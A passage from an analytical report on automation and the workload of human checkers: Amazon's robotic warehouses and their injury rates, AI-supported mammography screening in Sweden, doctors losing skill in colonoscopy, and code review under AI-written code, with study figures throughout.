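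Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, were those that made the worker miss work. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties or a different job, but not to missed work. Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones.

The same change in the work can plausibly have both effects. The robots took over heavy lifting and long walks, which removed many chances for workers to fall or badly hurt their backs. Workers still do the reaching, gripping and turning, but faster and with less variety.

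Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to that pace. The increase was especially large in busy periods such as the winter holidays and Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, according to *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), an article from Greenwood's own university, George Mason. This is useful evidence because fixed differences between buildings can't explain a gap that widens when orders surge. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting" but described picking targets sometimes two to three times as high as those at traditional sites. Some reported burnout, and others said they would "zone out".

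Whether total injuries rise or fall depends on how common each kind was to begin with. If a traditional warehouse has three severe and three non-severe injuries per 100 workers, the study's percentages imply 1.8 severe and 5.3 non-severe injuries at a robotic one, so the total rises from 6 to 7.1. The total falls only if severe injuries start out nearly twice as common as non-severe ones. It also counts a broken leg the same as a sore wrist.

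Whether an injury counts as severe also depends on management. A sprained wrist is severe by this definition if the worker stays at home, but non-severe if a manager finds them a desk job. If robotic sites were more willing to offer light duty, some of the 40% drop in severe injuries would only be a change in how injuries were classified. Reclassification could explain the entire rise in non-severe injuries only if severe ones were initially nearly twice as common as non-severe ones, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

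Studies of factory robots have found mixed effects on workers' health. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) reviews studies that found fewer work injuries where firms adopted robots in the United States and Germany. In South Korea, compensation claims also fell, most of all for permanent disabilities, which resembles the drop in severe injuries at Amazon. In Norwegian manufacturing, however, robot adoption was associated with more sick leave, and the additional musculoskeletal diagnoses were mostly among manual workers in routine jobs. The effects on workers' health may therefore depend as much on how employers organize the work around the robots as on the robots themselves.

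### The dispute over Amazon's injury rates

Earlier reports by journalists and unions seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Reveal, a publication of the Center for Investigative Reporting, found that the rate of serious injuries from 2016 to 2019 was 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its other warehouses, according to Engadget. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, put the 2019 rate at robotic sites at 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, 54% higher than at non-robotic sites, according to the labour law blog OnLabor.

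Much of the contradiction comes from different definitions of "serious". Reveal and the union coalition count any injury that leads to missed work or restricted duties, so their figure combines two categories that Burtch and colleagues separate. That could explain why the combined rate is higher at robotic sites even though fewer people miss work. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since a 50% difference would require non-severe injuries to outnumber severe ones by more than three to one at traditional sites.

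Amazon's robotic warehouses also handle smaller items, so simple comparisons with other sites mix the effect of the robots with the effect of the goods. Reveal also reported that the serious injury rate at a warehouse in Tracy, California, nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. That comparison holds the building constant but covers only one site. Amazon cites company data for 2022 in which robotic sites had lower rates than non-robotic ones, both for all recordable injuries (those that need more than first aid or affect the person's work) and for those that caused lost working time. This is another simple comparison, and the trade publication BTW Media points out that such company figures are only observational.

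A separate argument concerns Amazon as a whole. The Senate report calculates these rates from federal data:

| Year | Recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers, Amazon warehouses | Same rate, all US warehouses with 1,000 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon prefers large warehouses as the benchmark because the buildings it includes in the comparison have 1,400 employees on average. But Amazon ran 168 of the 255 warehouses in that category in 2023, so the benchmark largely reflected its own injury rate. The average injury rate for warehouses of all sizes was 4.8. In every year from 2017 to 2023, Amazon's rate was nearly double the rate that Senate staff calculated for warehouses Amazon doesn't run.

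Amazon has long presented safety as its top priority. Fortune (2019) reported that Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, described it that way and said that ergonomic design was engineered into the systems. The company also says that between 2019 and 2023 its US recordable injury rate fell by 28% and its rate of injuries that led to time off work fell by 75%. In October 2026, InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, said that the two rates had fallen by 43% and 70% worldwide since 2019, according to the company's latest figures.

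The improvement seems real, but measuring from 2019 makes it look larger. Amazon's rate was 24% higher in 2019 than in 2017, and it fell only about 10% from 2017 to 2023.

Musculoskeletal disorders, which include strains, back injuries and carpal tunnel syndrome, rose from 45% of Amazon's recordable injuries in 2021 to 57% in 2023. Combined with the rates in the table, these shares imply that musculoskeletal injuries rose from about 3.4 to 3.7 per 100 workers, while all other injuries fell from about 4.2 to 2.8. These figures cover warehouses with and without robots, but they show a similar shift from accidents towards strain.

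### Does the pace cause the injuries?

In 2020 Amazon started Project Soteria, an internal effort to find out what raised injury risk. Early in the pandemic, the company had temporarily stopped disciplining people for working slowly and had given workers more time off. The Soteria team found that both policies lowered injury risk and asked to keep them. According to the Senate report, senior leaders refused because they worried about productivity and late deliveries. Two years later the team again linked speed to injuries and proposed a slower pace for some roles, but Amazon rejected that proposal too.

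In 2021, another team, Project Elderwand, worked out how many times per shift a person in one picking role could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury rose. Workers regularly exceeded that number. Amazon tested a way to enforce the limit but decided not to adopt it.

Amazon calls Soteria unsound and says its own economists found the methods flawed. The pandemic changed much else in warehouses at the same time, so the effect of discipline would have been hard to isolate. In response to Elderwand, Amazon says a pilot of forced breaks showed that they didn't work. Its broadest argument is that deliveries got faster over five years while injuries fell, because it moved stock closer to customers and cut steps from the supply chain. That may well be true, but delivery time is a poor measure of how many items a picker handles in an hour, so the trend is weak evidence of the effect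 of pace.

Washington state cited Amazon for ergonomic hazards, but after six weeks of testimony a judge threw out the citations and ruled that the state hadn't shown the pace of work to be hazardous. The decision, which survived an appeal, is a serious setback for the claim that Amazon's pace is dangerous, although a failure to prove a hazard at particular sites doesn't establish that the pace is safe everywhere. The peak-season pattern that Burtch and colleagues found is probably the best public evidence that pace matters, because it doesn't rely on Amazon's internal studies or on workers who chose to speak to Senate staff.

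### What the injury records can measure

The harm to workers in Amazon's robotic warehouses is visible because US law requires employers to log injuries. Productivity data alone would make the warehouses look like a success. Office workers have no comparable log, so evidence that their work has intensified comes mostly from their hours and self-reports.

However, Amazon fills in the log itself. The Senate report alleges that Amazon's first aid clinics delay referrals to outside doctors, and that this keeps some injuries below the threshold for recording. Amazon denies this and says a federal investigation of its records found only small clerical errors. In a 2023 University of Illinois Chicago survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers, 41% said they had been injured on the job (Retail Brew, 2023). That figure can't be compared with an annual rate, and injured workers may have been more likely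 to respond.

Injuries also show harm to workers, which is different from a decline in the quality of their work. A picker with a sore shoulder may still put the right item in the bin every time, and neither the study nor the Senate's figures include error rates for picking. The closest evidence of degraded work is testimony from workers who said they skipped safety steps to keep up, such as using a ladder properly or asking for help with a heavy box. Someone who has to meet a target for checking AI output could be tempted to skip steps too.

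The size of the effect doesn't apply to judgment work, though. Muscles and tendons wear out through repetition, and there is no reason to expect attention to decline by the same amount or over the same period. Unlike a worker in pain, a reviewer who has missed an error usually doesn't know that something is wrong. Some workers described zoning out, which is closer to Bainbridge's point that it is hard to stay attentive to monotonous work, but nobody measured what they missed.

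### Laws that limit quotas

California was the first state to regulate warehouse quotas. Its law took effect in January 2022 and applies to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across several, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations. These employers must give each worker a written description of every quota that applies to them. They may not fire or punish anyone for missing an unsafe quota, as KQED's *Newsom Signs First-in-Nation Law Protecting California Workers in Retail Warehouses, Like Amazon's* (2021) explained. By the end of 2024, four states had laws requiring warehouses to disclose their quotas, and senators had proposed a federal version.

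California fined Amazon nearly $6 million in 2024 over those written notices. An advocate who had helped workers alert the state told KQED that a company violating the notice rule may not be setting safe quotas either. In New York, unionized Amazon workers have won a state investigation of their warehouse under the state's safety laws, according to *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*, an article from Open Society Foundations, which funds advocacy groups.

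It is still unclear whether these laws have reduced injuries. California's law doesn't set a maximum number of items per hour, so an employer can comply by disclosing a demanding target, and workers have to show that a quota is unsafe before the law protects them. Warehouses in states with and without such laws report injuries to the same federal agency, so researchers could compare the two groups before and after the laws took effect.

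## Doctors who read scans and screen patients with AI

Breast cancer screening in Sweden is the best-measured case of automation reducing the workload of people who do safety-critical work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read in the usual way or with help from AI. They then followed the women for two years to find out which cancers the screening had missed. This gave them a direct count of mistakes, which Amazon's injury logs couldn't provide for its pickers.

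European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, because the second finds some cancers that the first missed. A review cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* estimated the gain at 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. That gain is small for twice the reading, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

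### How the AI divided up the reading

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read every scan, and a second also read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists had instructions to look at the scan before turning on the marks, but they could see the risk score from the start.

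The same 16 radiologists read scans from both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read. They could refer a difficult scan to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together whether to recall the woman for further tests.

The interim results, published in 2023 and covering the first 80,000 women, show how well the score sorted the scans:

| Risk score | Women in the AI group | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
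|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The scans that scored 10 made up 7% of the total but contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. A second reading of a scan in the lowest group would almost never have found anything, so dropping it did little harm.

### Fewer readings, more cancers

At that interim stage, radiologists had done 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the other group. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same reduction for the full trial. Radiologists reading alone referred 3.8% of scans to consensus meetings, compared with 3.7% under double reading, although the researchers had worried that they would refer more.

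The number of readings only approximates radiologists' workload. Lång and colleagues estimated that the interim saving came to 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 scans an hour, but they didn't measure how long readings took. Each reading may have taken longer, since radiologists looked at some scans twice and often had no colleague to catch a mistake. The mix of scans also got harder. Scans with a score of 10 still got two readings each, while most others got one instead of two, so scans with a score of 10 rose from about 7% to 13% of all initial readings. Still, the average reading would have had to take 79% longer to cancel out the saving, which seems very unlikely.

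Screening with AI also found more cancers. The full trial detected 338 in the AI group and 262 in the other, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that hadn't reached the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which may never cause harm. Screening found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI (31) than without it (40). That difference could easily be chance, but it would also be expected if the AI scored this kind of tumour too low and a lone reader relied on the score.

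### The cancers that screening missed

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the clear result. They are the closest thing to a count of missed errors. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group (about 82 and 93 women). The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't establish that AI support reduced interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstated the result by reporting the 12% reduction without this uncertainty.

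The researchers designed the trial as a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, here 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so the AI method passed narrowly. The result makes an increase of 20% or more unlikely, but it doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. It is still consistent with a rise of up to about 3 interval cancers per 10,000 women screened. The margin was a judgment about how much risk might be acceptable in return for much less reading. A programme with plenty of radiologists might reasonably have chosen a stricter one.

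The trial's clearest gain in accuracy was in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. The share of cancers missed was therefore about a quarter lower with AI, but interval cancers per woman were only 12% lower. These reductions differ because sensitivity also rises when screening finds cancers that nobody would have noticed during the follow-up. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer found afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups roughly the same number of tumours, so most of the extra ones would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never. Earlier detection probably helps the patient if the cancer would have been found later, but if it would never have been found, detecting it leads to treatment she didn't need. *Augmentation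 or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the trial's published analyses did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### Why the load fell

The AI in this trial took over part of the checking itself. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for screening every 18 months to two years, so the number of mammograms depends on the population and the screening rules. Reading mammograms faster doesn't produce more of them, whereas faster spinning sent the weavers more yarn.

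Because the number of scans coming in was fixed, the radiologists could drop some second readings without hurrying the first ones. They used the AI's risk score to choose which to drop, and the remaining reader still had a chance to catch a cancer that the AI had scored too low. The researchers could also check whether this was going wrong by matching the women to a regional cancer registry. They planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women.

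Other programmes with different set-ups have had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that in Denmark's national programme, reading fell by 33.5% after AI came in, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false alarms fell. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither was a randomized trial, so other changes could explain part of the difference. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised detection by 13.8%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. A programme like this can't save work the way Sweden did, because it has no second reading to cut.

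Radiologists could also end up doing as many readings as before if more women are screened. With 44% fewer readings per woman, the same staff could screen 79% more women. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a paper about Germany, predicts that the workload will grow because guidelines now recommend screening for younger and older age groups too. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists would spend the freed time on more complex work with patients. That would be the focus mechanism from Gans and Goldfarb's model, but the trial didn't track what the radiologists did with the time. A hospital could instead use it to clear a backlog or leave a vacancy unfilled.

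### Colonoscopy without the AI

The main evidence that doctors get worse after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that could become cancer. The usual quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

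*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. The centres used the detector only on some days, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The study compared unassisted examinations in the three months before the detector was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

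Their unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. It was very uneven across the centres:

| Centre | Unassisted detection before AI | Unassisted detection after AI | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
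| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell the most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change.

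Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might explain the fall instead, because the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382. If so, the study would be evidence that a heavier workload makes doctors check less well, with AI playing no direct part. But the doctors' total workload may have risen by less than this. The counts cover only diagnostic examinations, and they rose mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. If the same doctors had been doing the screening examinations, they may have swapped one kind of work for another.

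That swap could have changed the mix of patients, which seems a more serious problem. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed after the adjustments. Zhou also notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. Those times would also have helped to test Osmani's explanation.

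The study's figures for examinations with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, down from 28.4% a few months earlier, when they had no AI. AI normally raises the rate, so something else, such as a healthier set of patients, may have lowered detection in the later examinations, both with and without AI. Deskilling that the AI only partly made up for could also explain the drop, which is small enough to be chance.

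Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose their skills in three months, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. This is a good objection to the idea that skill fades without use, as Bainbridge described in plant operators, especially because these doctors still worked without AI on many days. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that doctors who come to rely on AI are less motivated and focused when it is off. The objection is weaker here, because a habit of attention could plausibly change within weeks. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which people detected fewer cancers on mammograms when they expected AI support.

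### Later studies found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't need a laboratory result.

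| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change between the first and last phases excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, although the two studies used different measures. The evidence for inexperienced doctors is weaker, because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase and the group had up to two years to improve through ordinary practice.

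The Norwegian trial doesn't directly contradict the Polish study. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring about skill but less so about safety, because hospitals that adopt AI normally keep it, and the system can fail on any day. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues comes closer to that situation, and found that unassisted detection held up after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this "a reassuring signal", but ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden a modest loss.

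The Polish result raises a possible problem for the mammography trial too. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that in trials where the same doctors work with and without AI, exposure to AI may lower their unassisted performance and so make the AI look better. The Swedish radiologists did switch between the two. However, the group without AI had a detection rate of 5.0 per 1,000, about the same as the programme's rate before the trial, so there is no sign that their unassisted reading got worse. The die may have helped by keeping them reading without AI in about half their sessions. Radiologists at a clinic that uses AI for every scan would not get this practice.

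### When the AI is wrong

Laboratory experiments show much larger harms than the screening trial does. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists classify mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with an AI suggestion that was deliberately wrong for some scans. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, accuracy was roughly 80% when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the very experienced. Part of that gap exists because correct suggestions raised accuracy, so it overstates the harm from wrong ones. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't always mean missing a cancer.

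Experience protected people better in an experiment on brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans where the AI had raised a false alarm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The groups were tiny, and false alarms may be easier to dismiss than false reassurance. In chest X-ray studies, even experts followed wrong advice, and warning clinicians that the system was unreliable didn't prevent this. Sánchez reviews a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were also misled, but judges that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies.

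The Swedish radiologists don't seem to have followed the AI blindly. They recalled only 39% of the women whose scans it put in the top 1% for risk, although they were told to recall all of them except obvious false alarms. Looking at each scan before turning on the AI's marks may have helped them form their own view. The AI was also right far more often than the AI in experiments that plant errors, so following it did less harm. But radiologists get less practice at spotting the AI's errors when those errors are rare.

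Scans with low scores are the most exposed to this problem. A single radiologist reads them, knowing that the AI has rated them low-risk. The trial's designers wanted the scores to influence readers, because a reader who expects few cancers raises fewer false alarms. But such a reader may also overlook a real tumour. At 50 scans an hour, a radiologist reading only scans with scores of 1 to 7 would find about one cancer every 100 hours. The interval cancer results suggest that any lapses in this group didn't outweigh the gains elsewhere during the 20 months of screening. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could still grow if studies keep showing that the AI is safe.

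## Code reviewers when AI writes most of the code

The Swedish radiologists had less to read because AI took over part of the checking while the number of mammograms stayed the same. Software companies have mostly used AI to write code, so reviewers have more to read.

A developer who wants to change a program usually works on a separate copy and saves the work as commits, which are small bundles of related edits. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge those edits into the main code. In code review, a colleague reads the proposal and can approve it, comment on it or ask for changes. Automated tests usually run as well, but they catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for.

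Review is often the last time anyone other than the author looks at a change before it reaches users. A reviewer may notice a security hole, a safeguard that no longer runs, or code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. Review also spreads knowledge of the code, which engineers need when a system fails. AI companies rely on review too, because they use software to train, test and monitor models. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said in a June 2026 talk that writing code rarely slows her team down any more. Verification, code review and security have become the bottlenecks instead, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*.

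### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens to reviewers, based on a study of an unnamed business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for commercial AI coding tools and set no limit on their use.

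The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They estimated AI's effect by comparing the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The researchers attribute a gain of about 46% to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so the researchers can't tell how much of it came from AI.

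The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because more people were submitting them. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. If the median is a fair guide, a reviewer would have had to read about three and a half times as many lines as before to read everything.

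Reviewers didn't read everything. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Because the total tripled, the counts changed much more than the percentages suggest:

| What human reviewers did | For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | For the 310 that arrived in the same time by April 2026 |
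|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold, to 99. Only about 50 of the 310 pull requests had no automated review, so at least half of those 99 must have had one.

The table also shows that the number of reviews with comments rose by two-thirds, slightly faster than the number of reviewers, so careful reviewing didn't collapse. He et al. likewise found that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals (sign-offs with no written comment) roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have done a fairly fixed amount of careful reading each, which the company spread over three times as many changes. Because of rerouting, the number of pull requests per reviewer that got any human review rose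 by about 60% rather than 100%.

An approval without comments may mean that the reviewer read every line and found nothing wrong, or that they approved the change without looking. Review bots write about half of the comments at this company, so they may have already raised the small problems that a person would once have pointed out. A comment doesn't prove careful reading either, because trivial remarks count too. Even so, human reviewers were probably looking less closely by April 2026. They commented on only 31% of the pull requests they reviewed that month, down from 44% in early 2025, although longer changes normally attract more attention.

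These review figures describe the whole company before and after, with no comparison group. The productivity target, the AI tools and the review bots arrived at around the same time, so the study can't show how much of the change came from the heavier load alone.

### Slower reviews at hundreds of firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a different pattern across hundreds of firms. Using data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, they compared changes at firms that adopted AI coding agents with changes at firms that adopted later or not at all. This isolates the effect of agents only if the firms would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption much more at some firms than at others, for reasons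 that have little to do with the firms' growth.

Their estimates have changed as the data have grown. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms up to March 2026. Its results on review appear in an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). The November version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers up to August 2026. These and the other November figures here come from a summary in Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

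| Change after a firm adopts AI agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to merging (August) or approval (November) | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Share of workers who review (August) or total review labour (November) | +14% | +43.4% |
| Resolved issues, a measure of finished work | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |

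The last row is a reason for caution. In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out an increase in finished work of more than 12%, but by November their best estimate was 13.7%. Better agents or the change in the set of firms may explain the difference. The slowdown in review, by contrast, is similar in size in both versions.

In the November figures, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer once they started. A queue can explain the longer wait better than it explains the longer reviews. Those may be partly due to more returns, since the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled in the August version. Each return adds time while the author revises the code and the reviewer reads it again, so some of the extra review time is probably spent waiting rather than reading. Chen and Stratton's model allows for the possibility that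 AI lowers the quality of drafts as well as increasing their number.

The firms responded by moving people into review. Coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. Review labour grew slightly faster than the number of pull requests, so each one received about 6% more. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. This is what Gans and Goldfarb's focus mechanism would predict.

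These results changed the mind of Woodruff, a software writer who had argued a few days earlier that most teams faced with a flood of code end up rubber-stamping it. He now thinks the typical firm reviews code more carefully, and that the bottleneck is a working safeguard because reviewers catch weak drafts and send them back. But he worries about how managers will respond to the paper's simulation, in which software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace and 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. A company could try to capture that difference with better tests and smaller changes, or it could approve more code without reading it, and either would shorten the approval times that managers see.

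Hiring more reviewers also has limits. In 82.8% of the reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, and a new employee can't do that kind of review until they have learned the system.

### How much of the extra code reaches users

Demirer and colleagues examined the whole path from code to finished product. They combined public activity on GitHub, the main site where developers share code, with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. Their data cover more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026. They matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by 2026 too many apparent non-users might have been using AI privately.

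The study estimates the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. With all three, developers produced these multiples of their previous output:

| Stage | Output with all three kinds of AI tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
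| Releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the gain in commits carries over to pull requests, but most of the gain in pull requests doesn't reach releases. This pattern fits the weak-link model and is the basis of the study's elasticity estimate of 0.25. The pattern suggests that the main constraint comes after someone proposes a change.

Review could be that constraint, but the study doesn't isolate its effect. Product decisions, quality testing and legal compliance also come between a pull request and a release, and some public projects have only one developer. Release counts may also understate progress, because a release with twice as many improvements still counts as one. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large app marketplaces but no increase in use of new apps during their first three months. Their only evidence on quality comes from ratings and downloads, so the study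 supports the idea of a human bottleneck but doesn't show whether reviewers do their job worse.

### Why reviewers skimmed at one company and slowed down at others

The slowdown that Chen and Stratton found also occurred at the company with the productivity target. A study by He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-labelled ones took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review and received about 9% more human comments. Among pull requests that received a human review with comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times fell again in 2026 because fewer changes went through this slower review process.

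The two studies also measure care differently. Chen and Stratton report the average number of comments per pull request, while He and colleagues report the share of pull requests with any commented human review, which fell from 39% to 21%. The average can rise while the share falls if reviewers comment more on some changes and not at all on others. Something like this seems to have happened at He and colleagues' company, where average human comments per pull request also rose after the mandate. The same could be true at Chen and Stratton's firms, and the averages wouldn't show it.

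AI comments may hide another part of the difference. In the August version, AI wrote 23.3% of review comments by March 2026. If the count of comments per pull request includes those, and AI wrote almost none before, a 35% rise in all comments would mean human comments rose by only about 4%. Reviewers would still be keeping up their standards, but there would be much weaker evidence that they had become more thorough.

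The two settings probably differ most in how much pull requests rose. At the company with the target, pull requests rose by 210% and the number of reviewers by 50%. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, pull requests rose by 36% and review labour by 43%. A firm can handle a rise of a third by reassigning some developers to review. If pull requests triple, a firm would have to triple its review labour to give each change the same attention, and few companies have that many people who know the code.

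Volume can't explain everything, though. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI, another analytics vendor, on more than 10,000 developers. On average, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but their reviews took 91% longer.

The public target may have pushed the other company towards faster approval. When success is measured in merged pull requests, a slow reviewer lowers a colleague's count as well as their own. He and colleagues checked whether engineers were gaming the target and found little sign of it. For instance, pull requests got longer, whereas splitting up work to raise the count would have made them shorter. Those checks covered the people who wrote the code, so they provide less evidence about whether reviewers felt pressure to approve it. Data from only one company also can't separate the effect of the target from the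 effect of the volume.

Timing seems less important. Chen and Stratton's November data run four months later than He and colleagues' data, so newer AI models alone can't explain why only one study found thinner review. Selection may matter more because, as Woodruff points out, firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than average. But the company He and colleagues studied isn't typical either. It was unusually eager to adopt AI and could afford to, so it may be an early example of what happens elsewhere once AI writes nearly all the code.

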